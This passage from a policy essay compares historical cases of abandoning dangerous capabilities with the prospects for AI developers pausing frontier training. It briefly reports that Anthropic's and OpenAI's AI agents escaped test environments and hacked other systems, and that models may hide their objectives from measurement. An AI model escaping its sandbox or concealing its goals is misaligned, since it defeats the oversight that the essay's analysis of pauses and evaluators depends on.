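In three of these four cases, the owner had little need for the capability by the time of the decision to give it up. Evidence from before the decisions supports this, so the claim doesn't rest on the circular argument that the owners must have had little need for what they gave up. General Wheeler told Nixon's council that the biological weapons gave the country only a modest ability to retaliate. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, and South Africa's bombs lost most of their purpose when Cuba agreed to leave Angola.

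Libya is the exception to the pattern of giving up capabilities that had little value to their owners. Its leaders were still paying for a bomb that they thought was within reach. Gaddafi gave up the program because Britain and the United States offered him something he valued more, and because they had penetrated his supplier. It therefore seems almost necessary that a capability have little value to its owner before the owner will give it up, although a good enough offer can substitute for this.

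A capability's low value is far from enough to make an organization give it up. P. W. Botha kept South Africa's nuclear bombs for months after the Angolan settlement, and the American biological weapons program grew for years alongside a large nuclear arsenal. Low value also doesn't ensure that an organization gives up a capability for good, since IBM dropped facial recognition easily and resumed it just as easily.

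Having a substitute is less important in whether an organization gives up a dangerous capability. Both superpowers could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, but only the American government treated that as a reason to give up its biological weapons. Substitutes matter most when other people depend on the product, as DuPont's customers did.

### Who could object, and who could give the order

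None of the four lasting endings required overcoming a powerful group that knew about the plan and got nothing in return. Nixon's generals barely objected to ending the biological weapons program, and scientists at Fort Detrick moved to cancer research. Gaddafi's negotiators kept the talks secret from officials who wanted to resist. The industries that used CFCs fought restrictions for years, but DuPont stopped leading that fight once it expected to profit from substitutes.

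Drawing on earlier research, Egeland reports in *A theory of nuclear disarmament* that South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the laboratories that made the bombs "staunchly resisted renunciation behind closed doors". Secrecy kept voters and most politicians out of the argument, but not the program's managers. De Klerk could still overrule the managers because they were few and their organizations had other work.

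The best candidate for a necessary condition is that the people who want to keep the capability are weak, excluded from the decision or compensated. The American chemical weapons case supports this. The same review covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the chemical weapons had military backing, and the government kept most of them for decades.

A senior sponsor who follows up seems more important than a new one, though a new leader helps because he can end a program without admitting a mistake of his own. Gaddafi had ruled for 34 years when he made his decision, and DuPont's chairman reversed his own position within three weeks. Yeltsin was new and willing to blame his predecessors, but he left the officers who ran the program to carry out his decree, and it failed.

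### Rivals and the cost of carrying on

Three of the four lasting endings happened without a rule that bound rivals. Nixon acted before there was a treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty that South Africa joined lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Egeland finds that in a wider set of cases, change "invariably took place through unilateral, domestic action", except for arms control between Washington and Moscow.

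A binding rule is probably necessary only when a rival would gain directly from an organization's restraint and the organization could not easily bear the loss. DuPont needed such a rule because its competitors could have taken its customers. The United States lost little when the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, since American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Amazon could leave police searches to Clearview because it earned little from them.

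Legal and diplomatic penalties were important in the cases of South Africa, Libya and Meta, but they worked only when the owner expected that giving up the capability would bring relief. South Africa and Libya both held out while they expected no reward. The American biological program faced criticism but no sanctions, so such penalties can help but aren't necessary.

### Accidents and inspections

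Accidents explain when organizations made these decisions better than they explain whether the decisions lasted. The dead sheep in Utah, the mislaid anthrax and smallpox of 2014 and the break-in at Hugging Face all quickly led to reviews or halts, but two of the three produced only pauses. The Soviet government covered up the accident at Sverdlovsk and continued its biological weapons program. An accident seems to prompt a review or halt only when outsiders can find out about it and put pressure on the capability's owner.

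Inspectors did not cause the owner to stop in any of the four cases, and the United States destroyed its biological weapons without them. An owner that wants to stop can do so unobserved, but inspections can uncover what it has left behind. Without inspections, the CIA's toxin and Libya's hidden shells were discovered only through unrelated events.

Verification matters more when an organization will give up a capability only if its rivals do, because it then needs to know that they have complied. Scientists can detect banned CFCs in the air, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to detect Soviet violations.

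### Why some endings lasted

One main difference between the lasting endings and the temporary ones is that the owners in the lasting cases lost much of the means to resume. After Pine Bluff closed, for example, the Army would have needed years rather than weeks to restart production. In the temporary cases, OpenAI could resume training from saved models, and the flu researchers still had their viruses.

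The other difference is whether something still discourages the organization from going back to the capability once public attention has moved on. Meta is still subject to the Illinois privacy law, and South Africa would have to leave a treaty or deceive inspectors to rebuild its nuclear weapons. The protests of June 2020 placed no lasting obligation on IBM.

Organizations also give up a capability more easily when they can get it back. Mattiacci and Jones modeled how countries move between having no nuclear program, pursuing weapons and acquiring them. They found that countries with more latent capability, meaning the technology and skills to build a bomb, were more likely to start a program but also more likely to abandon one, because they could restart it cheaply. When the United States dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War, it similarly kept a reserve of retired ones as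 "a sort of insurance policy", according to New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*.

Letting an owner keep more of what it built may persuade it to end a program, but makes it more likely to restart the program later. South Africa's case suggests that a lasting disincentive can partly resolve this trade-off, since the country kept the uranium from its bombs and has not rebuilt them.

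### How many states gave up nuclear weapons programs

Larger collections of cases allow a rough check on this pattern. Most concern nuclear weapons, and their totals depend heavily on definitions. The Washington Institute's *The Prospects for Nuclear 'Roll Back' in Iran* (2004) counts nine rollbacks since World War II, or ten if Libya kept its word. *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020) counts countries that gave up either nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them, and finds roughly three times as many as have kept arsenals, which implies about 27, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) also uses a broad category, "nuclear weapon activities".

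Most of these countries stopped before they had a bomb. Among the Washington Institute's ten, this was true of Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and Libya. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited bombs from the Soviet Union, and only South Africa had built its own. These four are the only countries in Mehta's larger count that gave up finished weapons, and they make up about 15 percent of its implied total.

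Some of the others may never have wanted a bomb. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* identified a strategy between pursuing weapons and giving them up, which he called nuclear hedging: a country keeps the option of building a bomb without deciding to build one. Levite's *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) went further and argued that alarmist intelligence estimates had attributed an intention to build weapons to countries with little or no desire for them. When such a country later turned out to have no bomb, researchers could mistake this for a reversal.

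### What predicted a reversal

Levite gives the United States most of the credit for restraint because it created a political climate that encouraged countries to hold back. Scheinman (2021) similarly writes that American diplomatic pressure played an outsized role in ending secret programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Mehta's statistics and case studies point to a combination of rewards that let leaders save face, sanctions, and the threat of force, which closely fits the case of Libya.

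Air University Press's review of Mehta's book, *Delaying Doomsday*, raises two problems. First, Mehta recorded sanctions only as present or absent, although freezing one official's bank account is very different from cutting off an industry. Second, threats may also create demand for nuclear weapons, because fear of attack is one reason governments want them. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn thinks this has happened in Iran. According to Russia Matters, he said the war there has greatly increased the country's incentive to build a bomb, although he would still bet that there will be only nine nuclear-armed states in ten years.

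The effect of treaties is also disputed. Mattiacci and Jones found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting programs but makes countries that already have programs less likely to give them up. One possible reason is that countries that start despite the treaty are unusually determined. Another is that the treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear powers, which Egeland argues gives them a way to justify their arsenals. Egeland quotes Tony Blair's claim that Britain "has the right to possess nuclear weapons".

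Treaties look more effective against chemical weapons. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) examined 42 alleged chemical weapons programs and 21 alleged biological ones between 1946 and 2010, and concluded that about half of the accused countries had never had a program. The great majority of the others later ended theirs. The study then looked for combinations of conditions that preceded these endings, and found that joining the Chemical Weapons Convention was enough by itself to account for some of them, as was a change of regime. But governments often join a treaty because they have already decided to disarm. Libya, for example, joined in January 2004, weeks after announcing that it would give up its chemical weapons.

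Poor Toulabi's data also support the idea that a program is easier to give up when its constituency is weak. Most programs employed between a few dozen and a few hundred people. The American biological program had about 3,400 staff, and the Soviet one had 65,000 at its peak, though other estimates are much lower. The Soviet program was the largest, and a president could not close it by decree.

Egeland concludes that stigma, a widespread feeling that a weapon is unacceptable, is necessary for a country to give up a nuclear arsenal. This is plausible for South Africa, which wanted to be a respected member of the international community, but it does not fit the other cases well. Gaddafi wanted trade and safety, and DuPont wanted a market for its substitutes. Egeland's cases also weaken the idea that a country must first feel safe, since Sweden dropped its nuclear program while the Soviet Union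 was building up a huge arsenal nearby.

### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas's list extends beyond weapons programs, but it mixes several kinds of restraint. Some technologies were only delayed, such as mechanized sawmills, which English investors left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Cost or bureaucratic disputes stopped others. Maas finds only a few cases in which treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seems to have been decisive, and he calls the entries candidates that need more study.

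The cases closest to giving up a capability include the American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, which ended with a treaty. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes that technology as limited and unreliable, so the case fits the pattern of giving up capabilities of little value. Maas suggests that unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and earns nothing in the meantime, when one institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. Sandberg similarly thinks bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology and a single body decides, and tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and in demand.

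The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted despite a strong temptation to use them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes three cases researched by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but scientists and activists have prevented most research on it.
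- Many countries have restricted nuclear power, and American safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran no such trial until several vaccines had been approved.

The benefits behind these sums would mostly have gone to the public. An oil company could not have charged the world for a cooler climate, and Pfizer might have earned little more from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to a strong temptation. The sums are therefore not a strong counterexample to the idea that people give up only what is worth little to them, since a technology may be worth little to its owner even when its value to society is enormous.

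The three cases support the idea that norms and accidents matter. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, although Korzekwa cannot tell how much such disasters changed opinion and how much they simply give opponents good examples. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. But a norm held by a small community can weaken quickly. In 2006, the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold within two years.

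### The cases that researchers miss

All these collections omit programs that stayed secret. Had South Africa never admitted to its bombs, the datasets might list it as a country that only considered building them. Governments can also fail to recognize a real termination. Iraq ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programs about a decade before the United States invaded in 2003 to remove them.

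Researchers who select cases because they ended cannot tell how often a given condition leads to an ending. Suppose that all ten endings in a collection involved capabilities of low value. If the world had 20 such capabilities, half of them ended, and if it had 200, only 5 percent did, but the ten cases would look the same either way. Studying endings can still show that a condition is not necessary, when an ending occurred without it. The failures among the nine cases help with estimating frequency, but they include only failures that somebody documented. A company that quietly considered withdrawing a product and kept it would leave little trace.

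Many collections of cases also group giving up a capability with never building it. About 180 countries besides Libya have concluded they are better off without nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Abating Demand*, but most had nothing to dismantle. The same chapter argues that a program, once started, changes a country's bureaucracy and politics, so removing the original motive is no longer enough to end it. Egeland adds a psychological reason, the endowment effect, in which people generally mind losing something more than they value gaining it.

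Egeland defines a "hard case" of nuclear disarmament as one in which a country dismantles its whole arsenal, has an active weapons industry with people who depend on it, and has a public culture that treats the bomb as essential. No past case fully meets all three conditions. South Africa meets the first and most of the second, but it could not have had a public culture built around weapons it did not admit to having.

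### Whether anything general can be learned

There is a serious argument that comparing these cases teaches nothing general. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases involve dictators, a chemical company and a few dozen biologists, so words like "value" and "constituency" mean different things from case to case. Anyone judging whether a constituency was weak also knows whether it lost, which could bias the judgment.

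Even the endings that have lasted may only be long pauses. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely to please dairy farmers, and allowed it again in 1949. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If Bostrom is right, we can learn from history how long an ending lasted, but not that it was final.

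The point about permanence is fair but has limited practical importance. An organization can end its own program even if somebody else later builds the same thing, and a delay of several decades can prevent a great deal of harm. The objection about numbers would rule out a precise formula, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. The American biological program shows that disarmament can happen without inspectors.

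Some comparisons also hold much of the background constant. Botha and de Klerk led the same party and had the same bombs after the same settlement, but only de Klerk planned to negotiate an end to apartheid. Nixon's two arsenals and Russia's civilian and military institutes can be compared in a similar way, and in both cases the part with less support was given up. These comparisons make it less likely that the pattern comes only from comparing very different organizations, though they are not controlled experiments.

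None of the four lasting endings involved an owner giving up something central to its income or power. The nearest example of that comes from outside dangerous technology. Egeland points out that Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while the trade was profitable, powerful interests defended it and the country was at war with Napoleon. Abolitionists had campaigned since the 1780s and won by getting Parliament to pass a law that applied to every British trader at once.

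## Whether AI developers face the conditions under which others stopped

A leading AI developer could stop in four ways, some of which require giving up much more than others. It can delay a release, which loses some sales but lets it keep using the model and training the next one. It can pause a training run, which loses time. It can shelve a finished model, which also wastes the money spent on training. Or it can leave frontier work. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, and OpenAI twice paused training and locked away a research model it had never meant to sell. No leading developer has yet shelved a flagship product or left frontier work because of the danger.

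### What frontier models are worth

DuPont earned 2 percent of its sales from CFCs, but Anthropic sells little except access to its Claude models. Those models brought in $17.0 billion between July and September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI is similarly dependent on its models. Google earns most of its money from advertising and could survive without frontier models, though it would lose a technology it now builds into its main products.

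A pause in training does not interrupt this income at first, because customers pay for models that already exist. But customers may soon leave if a rival's model is better. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to a little under 50 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to disappointing Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. That is one commentator's explanation, and sales still rose by $5.4 billion in three months.

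By early November, Anthropic had also signed leases and purchase agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $214 billion of that is conditional or can be canceled, and Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That is roughly $100 billion a year. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so it is counting on sales to keep growing.

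Anthropic could still afford a pause of some months. It sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from this offering and a private sale alongside it, and that about $71 billion of its commitments falls due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic could pay that year's commitments from the new money alone. Leaving frontier work would be harder to afford, because the company would be left owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had little use for.

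Anthropic was fairly open with investors about the danger. Its stock market filing said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended as they get better at hiding their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to little slowing down. He concludes that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The filing therefore discloses the risks to investors but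 gives them little reason to expect Anthropic to stop on its own.

### Who could order a halt

Nixon and de Klerk could each end a program with an order. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to having that power over training. Presumably Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can pause a training run or hold back a model himself, and the board can order him to. It is unclear whether the board must approve the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he had not seen any such explicit requirement in the company's prospectus.

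The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. All other shareholders elect the remaining three, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google, which own about 15 and 13 percent of the stock, have no general vote.

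The trust could therefore bring about a halt by appointing directors who wanted one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October, before the offering, the trust had left one of its four seats vacant, so the two sides of the board were equal and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz also reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

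Anthropic's structure makes it easier for its leaders to pause than for anyone else to force them to. Public shareholders could do little to prevent a pause because they cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If they accepted a large loss for safety, they would have a better defense in court than the directors of an ordinary company.

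At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025. Stokel-Walker describes a power to halt releases, and it is less clear whether that power extends to training. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

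OpenAI's board has already tried to use its power once, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the directors, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had fired him then left. A board that ordered a long halt against the chief executive's wishes would probably face the same opposition, with much more money at stake.

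### Staff, suppliers and a letter

The people who depend on frontier models are more numerous and better paid than the few hundred who worked on South Africa's bombs. Many employees own shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*), and a long halt would reduce that value. Even employees who plan to give their shares to charity have a reason to want a high price.

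Suppliers also own shares in Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought $26 billion of its stock in the private sale. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. These shares carry no general vote, but suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

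On the other side, employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The biologists of 1974 asked for more, since their letter applied immediately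 to named experiments that they wanted to do themselves.

These employees risked little by signing, so the letter is weak evidence that they would accept a halt that hurt their own company. But it does show that the staff are divided. A chief executive who wanted to pause would have some allies inside the company, and one who ignored an obvious danger might lose researchers who are hard to replace.

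### How long a pause the lead would cover

Suppose that a developer pauses while its rivals carry on. If its lead is the number of months a rival needs to catch up, then

lead after the pause = lead before − (length of the pause × share of progress that stops).

The leads are short. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, so each company's lead over its nearest rival was about zero. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best Chinese model available for download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best such American model, was about six months behind. If all progress stops during the pause, the developer ends up in these positions:

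| Length of pause | Against a level rival | Against Kimi K3.1 Pro | Against Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Half a month behind | 2.5 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead |
| 90 days | 3 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 2 years | 24 months behind | 21 months behind | 18 months behind |

A developer that pauses can lose less ground by continuing other research. If a 90-day pause stops only half of its progress, it ends up a month and a half behind a rival that had been level with it. OpenAI did something like this in the summer, when it stopped its largest run and kept smaller ones going.

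Two things could make the table wrong. If AI speeds up the rivals' research, they will close the same gap sooner. At double the pace, Kimi's developer would need six weeks instead of three months. But some followers may depend on the leader's models. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. A follower that relies on distillation would slow down if every leader paused, but if only one paused, the follower could copy the others.

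Judging by the numbers, a developer that paused for a few weeks could probably recover nearly everything it lost. A three-month pause would hurt it, and a two-year pause would probably end its position as a leading company.

### Rules for everyone

If every developer paused for the same length of time, none would fall behind. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once a treaty bound its competitors, and AI companies have started to ask for something similar. On June 4, 2026, in *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic called for a pause mechanism that countries could coordinate and verify. Axios described it as the first frontier developer to make such a call explicitly. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow" AI development, which is a weaker request than an immediate pause.

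In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

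The wait would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successors, and no American company would lose ground to another. But if foreign developers did not wait, a 90-day delay could use up the whole American lead over Kimi, and a second could put American companies behind. Each delay would set them back by less than 90 days, because people and older models could keep working. Still, a rule requiring a wait before every large step would need either foreign participation or a longer lead than American companies have now.

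Critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can, and Anthropic made its June announcement while preparing to sell shares. Other critics think Anthropic asks too little of itself. More than 1,000 people signed a November statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about.

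Both criticisms have some merit, but a rule can be useful even when its supporters are self-interested. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still cut CFC production. Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which would be a strange request if the only aim were to keep out competitors. The second criticism is harder to answer, because Anthropic could adopt a 60-day wait now and, by the arithmetic above, would fall at most two months behind OpenAI.

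### What officials could stop today

Officials have more power over sales than over training. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company earns 3 percent of its annual revenue in about 11 days, so losing access to the European market is probably a greater threat than the fine.

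Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may test how far the Act reaches. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe but could not interfere while an American company was training it.

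American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published policy. A promise to pause would have some legal force in California if a company wrote it into that policy. However, the fine is trivial next to the cost of a long pause, and the rule gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and voted to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

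No federal law gives an agency clear power to halt a training run because it is dangerous. According to Axios, the Trump administration has become an informal gatekeeper since Anthropic revealed Mythos in April. That influence depends on what the president wants, and Trump has opposed slowing down.

### Who would check

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outsiders more access than most weapons programs ever did. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

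The comparison with bank examiners overstates the strength of the arrangement, because examiners work for a government that can restrict or close a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Redactions can also hide much of METR's evidence from readers, as they did in its November assessment of Anthropic.

Evaluators inside a company could probably tell whether it had paused, which outsiders could not do during OpenAI's pause in the summer. Checking from a distance would be much harder. Inspectors could measure how much power a data center used, but the same chips train models and serve customers, so power use alone wouldn't show whether training had stopped. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is a model producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector would need the company's internal records to tell the two apart, as IAEA inspectors needed the operating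 records of South Africa's enrichment plant.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop some of its work and notify the others, who would stop similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement among competitors to hold back work might break antitrust law.

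METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle act as the shared auditor and tell each company whether the other had stopped. Neither company has agreed to this, and it would leave out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. But it would address the rivalry that matters most for a pause of a few weeks or months, because those two companies are almost level.

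### The case that developers would stop

The leaders of these companies say the technology could be catastrophic, and they have the authority to act on that belief. Investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and the company has enough cash to cover a pause of many months. A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing products. OpenAI has interrupted valuable work twice.

Anthropic has also accepted serious losses over a principle. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way. A district court largely agreed with it in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. This is better evidence than the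 company's statements because Anthropic held its position despite the losses. But the dispute was about a limit on how one customer could use Claude, and Anthropic kept building new models throughout.

If a model did something frightening enough, several conditions could change at once. Staff who signed the July letter might refuse to continue, governments might impose a common rule, and rivals might stop because they feared for their own safety. The intrusion at Hugging Face prompted a halt within days.

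### The case that they would not

Every owner that stopped for good either could do without what it gave up or received something it wanted more. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody is offering to pay them to stop. Their nearest rivals' models are as capable as theirs. Anthropic has told investors that its plans depend on faster progress, and it has ordered computing capacity that it can pay for only if it grows. The executives who would order a halt also judge whether the evidence calls for one, as DuPont's executives did for thirteen years.

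The pauses of 2026 also fit this view, since they were short and meant for repairs. If no repair were available, OpenAI would have to keep its largest runs stopped for months while customers moved to a competitor. OpenAI's employees and investors showed in 2023 that they can quickly reverse a board decision that threatens the company.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different acts. There is good evidence that developers will delay a release or pause a training run for weeks. They might shelve a model if a safer one of similar ability was nearly ready, since they would lose mainly what they spent training the shelved one. The evidence supports the skeptics about a unilateral pause of more than about three months, because developers' leads over competitors are too short and no company has tried such a pause. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped developing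 frontier models, it would give up most of its value, and nobody who could order this has proposed it.
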